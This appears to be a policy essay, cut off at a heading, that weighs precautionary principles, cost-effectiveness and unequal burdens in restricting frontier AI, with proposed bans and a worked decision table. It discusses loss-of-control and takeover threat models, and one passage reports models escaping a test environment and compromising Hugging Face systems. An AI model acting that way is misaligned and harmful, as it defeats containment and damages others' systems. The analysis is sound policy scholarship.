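# Precaution, cost-effectiveness and unequal burdens in restricting frontier AI development

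## What do precaution, cost-effectiveness and differentiated responsibility mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. United Nations University counts 50 notable models produced in the United States in 2025 and 30 in China. Ownership of the hardware is even more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

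If such systems went badly wrong, the harm would spread beyond the countries that built them. The most feared outcome is a catastrophe, which here means mass death or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Nobody knows how likely that is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. It also cites the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which told California's legislators that such nightmare scenarios have "no basis in reality".

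A government that has to choose under this disagreement can pick from a wide range of responses, running from mild to drastic:

- disclosure, where developers tell the government or the public about their systems
- safety conditions, where a developer may go ahead once it has checked for certain dangers and put safeguards in place
- approval, where a public authority must clear a system before its release
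- pacing, where rules slow the growth of AI capabilities without ending development
- a pause, where work on the most advanced systems stops until safety rules exist
- prohibition, usually of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks

US politicians took positions at both ends of this range in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20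 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills with the same aim in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

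Restriction here means any binding limit on developing frontier AI, from safety conditions on training to a full ban. The June order is voluntary, so it does not count as a restriction.

### The wording of 1992

Long before AI, governments had to decide how to respond to global dangers that science did not fully understand. In June 1992 they met in Rio de Janeiro and adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a list of 27 principles. The same year they concluded a treaty, the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC). Both texts contain three ideas that bear on whether to restrict frontier AI development: precaution, cost-effectiveness, and common but differentiated responsibilities.

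The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

The word "threats" means that precaution applies only when there is some ground for concern, though proof is unnecessary. The text doesn't specify how much ground is enough, and people who write about AI already disagree about this. Druzin and colleagues hold that alarm among a large number of leading experts meets the condition. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that it does, because experts disagree so sharply about both the dangers and the benefits.

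Harm can be "serious or irreversible" without being both. A flood can be serious even if the town rebuilds, and the loss of an obscure beetle is irreversible even if hardly anyone notices. An AI catastrophe would be both. Many lesser AI harms, such as a wave of fraud, are serious but still allow a government to learn from them and tighten its rules afterwards. The argument for acting before the evidence is in applies most strongly to harms that don't allow this.

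The phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" is central to the principle. Scientists mainly try to avoid accepting false claims, so they wait for strong evidence, even though this means missing some true claims for a while. People who make practical decisions may instead need to guard mainly against missing a real danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may or may not have a serious defect. The airline can be right to ground the plane even though nobody has shown that the engine is defective, because it is better to delay a flight unnecessarily than to take off with a defective engine.

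The engine is an easy case because delaying a flight costs little. Restricting AI could cost a great deal, so the words "cost-effective measures" matter. Under Principle 15, a government cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it can still reject a measure because it would not work or because a cheaper one would achieve the same result. Stronger versions of precaution also require the developer to prove that its product is safe.

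The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities comes from Principle 7. It means that all states share a duty to protect the global environment, but their obligations differ. The declaration bases the difference on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation" and on their capacity, with developed countries acknowledging a responsibility that follows partly from the "technologies and financial resources they command". Contribution and capacity often go together, but a rich country with no frontier AI developer of its own has the means to help and has done little to create the hazard.

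Article 3(1) of the UNFCCC makes this a guide for the treaty's parties. They should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities "and respective capabilities", and developed countries "should take the lead". Article 3(2) adds that countries that would bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden" under the treaty, especially developing countries, deserve full consideration. Later treaties sorted countries into groups with different duties.

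Article 3(3) combines all three ideas. It says the parties "should take precautionary measures" to anticipate, prevent or minimise the causes of climate change, then repeats the Rio formula on scientific certainty, with "should not" in place of "shall not". It adds that policies should be cost-effective so as to "ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost", and that they should take account of "different socio-economic contexts", which allows for differences between countries. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration similarly says states are to apply precaution "according to their capabilities". So the drafters did not treat the three as competing principles for a government to choose between. Whether any of this wording binds states, on climate or on AI, is a question for lawyers.

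These passages address when to act, at what cost and who should bear the burden, but none of them specifies how much safety is enough.

### Unknown odds and two ways of counting cost

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it means anything bad that might happen. To them, a decision is "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. When the probabilities are known, the standard calculation is to multiply the chance of a bad outcome by its severity, which gives the expected loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only textbook devices such as fair dice and coins have fully known probabilities. Treating any other decision as one under risk is a simplification. It is harmless for a machine part with a long record of failures, but much less safe for a new type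 of part whose failure probability is an expert's estimate.

Uncertainty is deep when no one can reliably assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a broader definition, which *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) quotes. Under that definition, uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty look for policies that perform acceptably across many possible futures, rather than the best policy for a single forecast.

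Frontier AI fits all three parts of that definition. Researchers disagree about how the system works, specifically whether more capable systems would tend to escape human control, so their probabilities also differ. People who agreed on the probabilities could still disagree about how to weigh faster cures for disease against a small chance of extinction. AI also matches the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's description, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped, of the hardest cases for precaution, which combine large benefits with a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can specify.

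The missing probabilities also affect how a government can count costs. The IPCC's glossary, *Annex I* (2022), distinguishes two methods that people often confuse. Cost-benefit analysis measures all the good and bad effects of an action in money and compares them. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes an outcome as given and compares the costs of different ways to reach it.

Suppose two rules would each halve the chance of an AI catastrophe, but one costs society 2 units and the other costs 10. Cost-effectiveness analysis picks the rule that costs 2, but it can't show whether halving the chance is worth that cost. Cost-benefit analysis can, but it also requires the chance of catastrophe without any rule, *p*, and the loss if it happens, *L*, in the same units as the costs. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, and halving the chance saves half of it. The cheaper rule is therefore worth having when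 *pL*/2 is greater than 2, or when *pL* is greater than 4. If *pL* is 6, the rule saves 3 units at a cost of 2. If *pL* is 3, it saves only 1.5, and a cost-benefit analyst would reject both rules. The rule that costs 10 is worse than the one that costs 2 at every value of *pL*.

Under deep uncertainty nobody has a trustworthy *p*, so the cost-benefit calculation has to use a guess. We can compare the cost-effectiveness of two rules without knowing *p*, as long as we know that both halve the chance, whatever that chance is. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than it looks, because somebody still has to establish that a rule halves the risk. Climate analysts can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide and degrees of warming, but there is no comparable measure for AI. Climate policy also has a goal against which to judge cost-effectiveness. The UNFCCC set out to prevent dangerous interference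 with the climate system, and the Paris Agreement later gave governments a more definite aim. States have not agreed on any such target for AI.

Critics of AI regulation often argue in cost-benefit terms. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that because AI's substantial benefits are certain and there is no consensus on the danger, the case against regulating for that danger now is overwhelming. They reply that the 1992 texts call for cost-effective measures, which is a different and less demanding test, and that Sunstein himself accepts a large margin of safety when no probability can be assigned to a potential catastrophe. Their reading of the texts is right, but governments still have to weigh costs against benefits. A government that chooses to halve the risk, rather than cut it by a tenth or by nine tenths, has made a judgment about how much safety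 is worth, even if it never calculated the value.

Both methods also add up costs across people who may have little in common. The IPCC warns that this is difficult in cost-benefit analysis, which has to combine the gains and losses of different groups at different times. The rule that costs 2 units in total might put most of that cost on countries that had no part in building the systems. Differentiated responsibilities are meant to address this uneven distribution, which the total would not show.

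### Where AI differs from climate

In the preamble of the UNFCCC, the parties acknowledge climate change as a "common concern of humankind", and an AI catastrophe would be one too. But the two hazards differ in ways that matter for the borrowed principles. People burn coal for electricity, which a wind turbine can supply as well, and the carbon dioxide is a by-product. With AI, the benefit and the hazard can come from the same ability, since a system with enough skill in biology to design vaccines may also be able to help design a pathogen. Limiting capability therefore removes some of the benefit, and there may be no safe substitute. Greenhouse gases come from so many sources that Article 3(3) calls for measures that "comprise all economic sectors", whereas a handful of companies build frontier AI. That makes the hazard easier to find and monitor, but an agreement without the United States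 or China would not cover most of it. There may also be little time to correct a mistake with AI. Warming builds up over decades, and governments can adjust as measurements come in, although some changes to the climate are irreversible too. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to United Nations University. If people permanently lost control of a system, no later policy could repair the error.

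There is also no longer reasonable doubt that human activity is changing the climate, whereas experts dispute whether the threat from AI exists at all. The climate science was less settled when governments were negotiating the climate treaty. In 1991 Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues see the same reasoning in today's warnings about AI. The reasoning is comparable, but the fact that the islanders were right about the climate is not evidence that people who fear AI are right about AI.

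### Where people part

People can accept every definition above and still want opposite policies. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders bill, told reporters that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times. McGinnis would put off any regulation aimed at that threat until regulators know more. This disagreement is partly about probability, and it is unclear how precaution applies when nobody can estimate that probability. Precaution might favor restriction, or it might count equally against it, since people also die when medicines arrive late. It is also unclear whether waiting would bring better evidence or only delay regulation.

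People who agree that the danger is real can disagree about how much benefit to give up for a given reduction in risk, and which rule would achieve that reduction with the least sacrifice. They also disagree about what one state's restraint achieves if its rivals carry on, and whether international law already obliges states to act. A country with no frontier developer may ask why it should wait longer for useful technology because of a danger it did not create, or why the few states that created the danger should decide how much of it everyone else must face.

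## Does precaution call for restriction, or does it contradict itself?

Whether precaution supports restricting frontier AI depends on which version of the principle is used. The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty. Most arguments about AI draw on one of three. Under the weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under the burden-shifting version, developers must show that their systems are safe. Under the catastrophe version, a government that cannot estimate the odds guards against the worst outcome.

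### Three versions of the principle

The weak version of the precautionary principle is the Rio wording, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls it a truism, because people wear seatbelts and buy smoke alarms without proof that they will need them. He still finds it useful, since some people demand certainty. In a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

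The weak version does not specify which measure to take. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. A government following this approach would need much less evidence to make AI developers disclose what they know than to ban their work.

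In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and adopted the burden-shifting version. Under their statement, the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". The statement applies precaution to any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. It leaves out costs and how much proof is enough. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, told the US Senate in 2002 that risky activities should wait until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto points out that this is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it requires certainty.

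The catastrophe version uses a decision rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Most people lean slightly this way. Sunstein observes that they would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average ($19.80). Someone following maximin would still give up the $20 if the chance were one in a million, because the rule ignores probability. That would be foolish for a person who knew the chance, so defenders reserve maximin for deep uncertainty and for outcomes terrible enough to justify a large sacrifice.

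### Who applies them to AI

Druzin and colleagues rely on the weak version when they argue that alarm among leading experts is reason enough to act. The best-known call for a prohibition goes further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale technological risks, published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

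This proposal is the burden-shifting version, with a demanding standard of proof. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He describes its logic fairly but understates its likely effect. A drug company knows which trials it has to run, but nobody has specified an experiment that would produce a consensus on superintelligence, so the prohibition might last for decades. Even after scientists agreed, the public could withhold its consent for reasons unrelated to safety.

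ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, argues from the worst case. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could overpower governments and that no human can control. On that definition, slowing down would only postpone the disaster, so Miotti wants every country to prohibit superintelligence while other AI development continues. His argument depends heavily on the definition. Hardly anyone would defend building something uncontrollable, but people dispute whether the systems that companies are trying to build would be uncontrollable, and defining superintelligence that way can't settle the dispute.

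ControlAI also drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026. The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who develops such a system, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. People charged with doing so intentionally could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce benefits or followed a voluntary safety code.

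The draft also covers skills that might lead to superintelligence, such as hacking and manipulating people. Deliberately improving these skills in an AI system would count as helping to develop superintelligence and carry the same maximum sentence. AI developers in general would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills or face fines. Before prescribing the precautions, ministers would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" setting out the threats, how each precaution reduces them, and why the precautions restrict no more than the threats require. Ministers would review this assessment at least every six months. So the draft applies the catastrophe version to anyone who deliberately pursues superintelligence or the skills that might lead to it, and something close to the weak version to the precautions it requires of developers in general.

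More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance of getting far beyond its second reading, due on 13 November.

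The American bill also has two tiers. No demonstration of safety would lift its permanent ban on superintelligence, whereas its pause and approval rules for other advanced AI shift the burden of proving safety to developers. The bill's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version that Common Dreams quotes in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* instead requires that the AI exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. Matching people at many tasks is a lower bar than exceeding them in most domains, and a court could read the broader wording to cover systems that companies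 already sell.

Some advocates of prohibition don't need a precautionary principle. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that societies routinely take stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, and that a halt would forgo useful AI and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Their case is strong if 10% is roughly right, but it combines a probability with an enormous loss, as a cost-benefit analysis would, whereas maximin doesn't use probabilities.

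### The charge that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", whereas the usual complaint is that it would be ruinously expensive.

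Regulation can take away benefits that would have saved lives. Requiring years of testing for new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the United States tried to ban asbestos, a federal court noted that many of the likely substitutes also cause cancer. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water might close small water companies and send their customers to private wells, which can contain more arsenic. In each case the regulation itself poses a possible risk to health, so a principle that forbids possible risks forbids the regulation, as well as doing nothing and every measure in between.

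The same reasoning applies to AI. A prohibition could delay treatments for fatal diseases, leave hospitals and power companies with weaker defences against criminals who use existing models, or let a less careful country take the lead. Nobody has proved that any of this would happen, but the strong version doesn't require proof, so anyone who uses it to argue for a ban on superintelligence would also have to use it to argue against the ban.

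Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because losses from the status quo trouble them more than gains they never receive, and because dangers that come easily to mind distract them from others. This explains part of the AI debate. A rogue agent makes the news, while a patient who dies because nobody discovered a drug doesn't know what she missed. But the same psychology may also lead people to underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, since nobody has seen one.

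Defenders of burden-shifting can reasonably reply that developers can carry a burden of proof without having to prove the impossible. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that the strong principle sends firms a clear message that they must research the risks of what they make. Sunstein himself admits that everything depends on what those with the burden must show. A developer can run tests to show that a model can't help a novice make a particular pathogen, and pass or fail them, but it can't show that no harm will ever follow. The charge of paralysis is therefore serious against Blackwelder's standard but weak against an approval system with specified tests. The October 2025 statement lies between them, because scientists can reach a consensus without certainty but nobody knows what would bring them to one.

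In a 2006 paper, *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued formally that precaution contradicts itself. He considers the rule that we should not choose an act if another is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome. He proves that this rule is inconsistent with a few conditions that, taken together, look like basic good sense. One of them, dominance, forbids preferring an act when the alternative does at least as well whatever happens. Another requires, roughly, that a large enough change in the likelihoods can reverse a preference.

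Peterson's rule can require giving up a large benefit for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose a prohibition carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, while pacing carries a two-in-a-million chance but would also bring a cure for most cancers. The rule selects the prohibition, and would do so even if the two chances differed by only one in a trillion. Kaivanto finds a similar fault in strong versions of the precautionary principle, which treat safety as a "protected value" that no amount of anything else can offset. This violates the continuity axiom, a standard assumption in decision theory that trade-offs are always possible at some rate.

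A defender of precaution could reject the axiom and say that no other benefit can outweigh human survival. That position is hard to accept because some chance of extinction remains even under a prohibition, for example from pandemics or war, and the defender would have to give up everything else for ever smaller reductions in that chance. Peterson concludes that no version of precaution can reasonably guide decisions with potentially fatal outcomes. That conclusion is too broad, because the weak version doesn't rank options at all and lets a government weigh the cancer cure.

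### The innovation-first case

Some opponents of restriction want to replace precaution altogether. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns "should not hold back concrete benefits" of AI (quoted in Kaivanto). They draw on the policy writer Adam Thierer, who would allow experiments with new technology by default unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with problems later if they develop.

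The philosopher Max More reached a similar view with his "proactionary principle", which protects the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. His best argument is that people often discover a technology's dangers, and the remedies, by using it, so a halt preserves the ignorance that seemed to justify it. In 1999 a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. More holds that the regulator's reaction set the field back by years, and that it could have required better-informed consent and extra safeguards without stopping the research.

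This is persuasive for most technologies. The gene therapy death was a tragedy for one family, and medicine learned from it. But people can fix problems later only if they survive and remain in control, and a catastrophe in the sense used here would leave nobody in that position. More's argument works better against a complete ban than against safety conditions or pacing, which let researchers keep studying advanced systems. Kaivanto also notes that Castro and McLaughlin's principle mirrors the strictest precaution. It protects innovation from trade-offs just as Blackwelder's standard protects safety from them, so it has the same defect.

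Trump put the innovation-first view more bluntly at the United Nations in September 2026: "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams adds that he seemed not to know the word's technical meaning and was proposing it as a better name for AI in general.

### Precaution for catastrophes only

Sunstein did not stop at criticism. Two years after his attack on the strong version, Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Where an outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators may do best to follow maximin and remove the worst of the worst cases. He attached four qualifications:

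- the precautions must not create catastrophic risks of their own
- regulators should choose the least costly means
- the burden should not fall heavily on those least able to bear it
- the extent of the precautions should depend on what they cost

Cost-effectiveness and concern for poorer countries thus limit precaution here, much as they do in the 1992 texts.

Sunstein tests the principle on global warming. If every nation could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe by paying $2 million, they should obviously pay. If removing it would halve everyone's standard of living, he would first want to see that the catastrophe had a real and not very low probability. This is sensible, but it requires an estimate of the probability, and the reason for using maximin was that no such estimate was available. For AI, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle clearly supports inexpensive restrictions such as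 mandatory safety tests. It gives much less support to an indefinite prohibition, because a government needs to know more about the odds before imposing a more burdensome measure.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say more exactly when maximin is reasonable. His argument, which Sunstein recounts, adapts three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice: some outcomes are catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities to them, and the person choosing cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures. Gardiner adds that the threat must be plausible enough to take seriously.

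AI clearly meets the condition about catastrophe. Plausibility is harder to judge, but it has become harder to deny. In July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents temporarily, but not that it could lose control of them permanently.

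The condition about probabilities is awkward for people who want a prohibition. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If figures like these are reliable enough to alarm a government, they may be reliable enough to calculate with, and then maximin is the wrong rule. Maximin may apply if the figures are worthless, but then its defenders can't cite them as evidence.

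The condition that AI meets least well is that gains above the minimum matter little. Rawls imagined people who would be nearly content with what the rule guaranteed them, but someone with an incurable disease would not be. Bengio signed the October 2025 statement, but he also says that frontier advances "could unlock solutions to major global challenges".

Supporters of a ban can answer that they would give up only a small part of AI. The Labour peer Hunt argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that targeted rules for the most powerful models would let beneficial applications flourish. If specialised tools could deliver nearly all the medical and economic gains, little would be lost and Gardiner's condition would nearly hold. But the same general abilities may produce both the benefits and the hazard, and the bills cover much more than superintelligence. The American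 bill would pause all advanced AI development, and ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to try to automate AI research.

Sunstein drops the condition because, he says, real problems almost never meet it, so a principle that required it would apply only to trivial cases. He would sometimes follow maximin even when people care a great deal about what they would lose by it. That makes the principle more useful but less definite, because it no longer contains any test for when the loss is too great. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2019) also calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under some conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable".

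The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge of paralysis with two tests in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution does not also recommend against it. Proportionality requires that the precaution fit the severity and plausibility of the threat, and favors measures with fewer harmful side effects.

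A rule under which any conceivable threat of mass death justifies a prohibition fails the consistency test, because the prohibition might itself lead to mass death by preventing the discovery of a vaccine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. A stricter rule would count a threat only if there is a credible account of how it would happen and substantial expert support for that account. Loss of control over AI might meet this standard while the loss of the vaccine does not, and the rule could then justify a prohibition without contradicting itself. If both threats meet it, the rule still could not justify a prohibition. Which of these holds depends on the evidence about the two threats. Sunstein's objection defeats precaution when the standard of evidence is very low, and Steel shows that precaution does not require so low a standard.

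Proportionality then favors the mildest measure that deals with the threat. Whether pacing would be enough or a prohibition is needed is again a question of fact. The precautionary assessment in ControlAI's draft comes close to putting Steel's tests into law, since ministers would have to argue that their precautions are both adequate and no stricter than necessary. The draft does not require such an assessment for its ban on superintelligence.

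### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of policy can depend on the decision rule. Suppose a government can let frontier AI proceed, pace it or prohibit it, and that advanced AI will turn out to be either safe or hazardous. The scores measure how much better or worse off society would be overall than with no advanced AI.

| | AI is safe | AI is hazardous |
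|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Pace | 80 | −50 |
| Prohibit | 0 | 0 |

Pacing gives up a fifth of the benefit if AI is safe, and it is assumed to avoid most of the damage if AI is hazardous.

Maximin ranks the options by their worst scores, which are −1,000 for proceeding, −50 for pacing and 0 for prohibition, so it favors prohibition. It would do so even if safe AI were worth a million instead of 100, which is why Gardiner's condition about forgone gains matters so much.

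A related rule, minimax regret, also uses no probabilities but gives a different answer. Regret is the gap between the score a government gets and the best score it could have had in the same column. Proceeding has a maximum regret of 1,000, because prohibition would have scored 0 in the hazardous case. Prohibition has a maximum regret of 100, which occurs if AI turns out to be safe. Pacing has a regret of 20 in the safe case and 50 in the hazardous case. The rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is pacing.

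If *p* is the probability that AI is hazardous, the government can calculate expected values instead:

- proceed: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- pace: 80(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 80 − 130*p*
- prohibit: 0

Proceeding is best when *p* is below 20/970, or about 2%. Pacing is best from there up to 80/130, or about 62%, and prohibition is best above that. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could therefore both support pacing.

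That range is wide largely because of the −50, which Miotti would reject. If pacing only delays the disaster, its score in the hazardous case should be close to −1,000. With −1,000 in that cell, pacing is never better than proceeding, and prohibition is the best choice under minimax regret as well as maximin. Prohibition also has the highest expected value once *p* is above about 9%. So people who want pacing and people who want a ban disagree largely about whether extra time would make hazardous AI safer, which we can't determine from a principle of precaution.

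Now suppose a rival country keeps building after this government prohibits, and the rival's AI makes prohibition worth −300 in the hazardous case. The worst outcomes are now −1,000, −50 and −300, so maximin picks pacing. Pacing also beats prohibition in both columns, so no value of *p* would make prohibition the best choice. A government that follows maximin therefore has to consider what its restriction can guarantee, and one country's ban doesn't guarantee that nobody builds the technology. This result also assumes that pacing still works while a rival races ahead. If the rival's AI lowered the score for pacing to −400, maximin would pick prohibition again.

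### Counting both kinds of mistake

In the table, the government decides once and learns nothing afterwards. Kaivanto adds evidence that the government can learn from, and argues on that basis that the weak forms of the precautionary principle and the "innovation principle" are compatible. European industry groups have asked for an innovation principle since 2013, under which EU institutions would fully assess how new rules affect innovation. On a modest reading, the principle only requires regulators to count the benefits that a rule would prevent.

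In Kaivanto's model, a regulator can mistakenly block a safe innovation (a type I error) or allow a hazardous one (a type II error). The expected loss from each mistake depends on how likely it is and how much damage it does. If the expected loss from wrongly blocking is far smaller than from wrongly allowing, the regulator should block the innovation (a red light) without waiting for better science. If it is far larger, the regulator should allow the innovation (a green light). In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor (an amber light). Weak precaution explains the red light and the weak innovation principle explains the green one, so the two don't conflict.

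The size of the amber zone depends on how well scientists can tell safe systems from hazardous ones. If they can't, monitoring is pointless and only the ratio of the two expected costs matters. In the table above, before the rival appears, wrongly prohibiting costs 100 and wrongly proceeding costs 1,000. With a 10% chance of hazard and only those two options, the expected cost is 90 for prohibiting and 100 for proceeding, so the result is red. At 5%, the expected costs are 95 and 50, so the result is green. Kaivanto suggests that people who distrust the science behave as if it could not distinguish safe systems from hazardous ones. Each interest group then relies on its own estimate of the costs, and the groups split between red and green, with none at amber.

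Regulators can make waiting safer with a sandbox, a trial limited in time and in the number of people it affects. The limits reduce the harm from wrongly allowing something while the regulator learns. This suits a narrow product such as a system that reads X-rays in a few hospitals, which can count the tumours it missed. But in the revised version of the paper, Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes suit foundation models badly. These general-purpose systems, which underlie most current AI products, have so many possible uses that nobody can credibly identify how bad a mistake would be. No regulator can list in advance everything people will do with a frontier model.

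## Should states act now or wait for better evidence?

Waiting and monitoring, as under Kaivanto's amber light, helps only if the evidence improves in the meantime. No AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control, has happened yet, so there are no past cases to count. Governments have to rely on expert opinion, a few incidents in which AI systems temporarily escaped their controls, and the risk assessments that AI companies write about their own models.

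### What the experts think

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey conducted in late 2023. The survey went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) responded. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was about 16% because a minority gave much higher figures.

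The low response rate leaves room for bias, since worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Some respondents were asked specifically about a disaster caused by human inability to control AI. That can't be more likely than a disaster from any AI-related cause, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. Respondents also gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the equivalent date for automating every occupation at 2116, although the two should arrive close together. People with firm probabilities in mind would not answer like this. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but it gives little reason to put the chance at 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

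Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster, so *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared experts with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The two groups debated for months in 2022, which did little to narrow their disagreement. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

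The superforecasters have a good general record, but they did badly on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk, though a person can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right that it won't end in disaster.

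Since then, some specialists have become far more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Most people in the field think such risks are more likely to be a few years away. The field is also small and its members know one another well, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent judgments.

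### Are the probabilities worth using?

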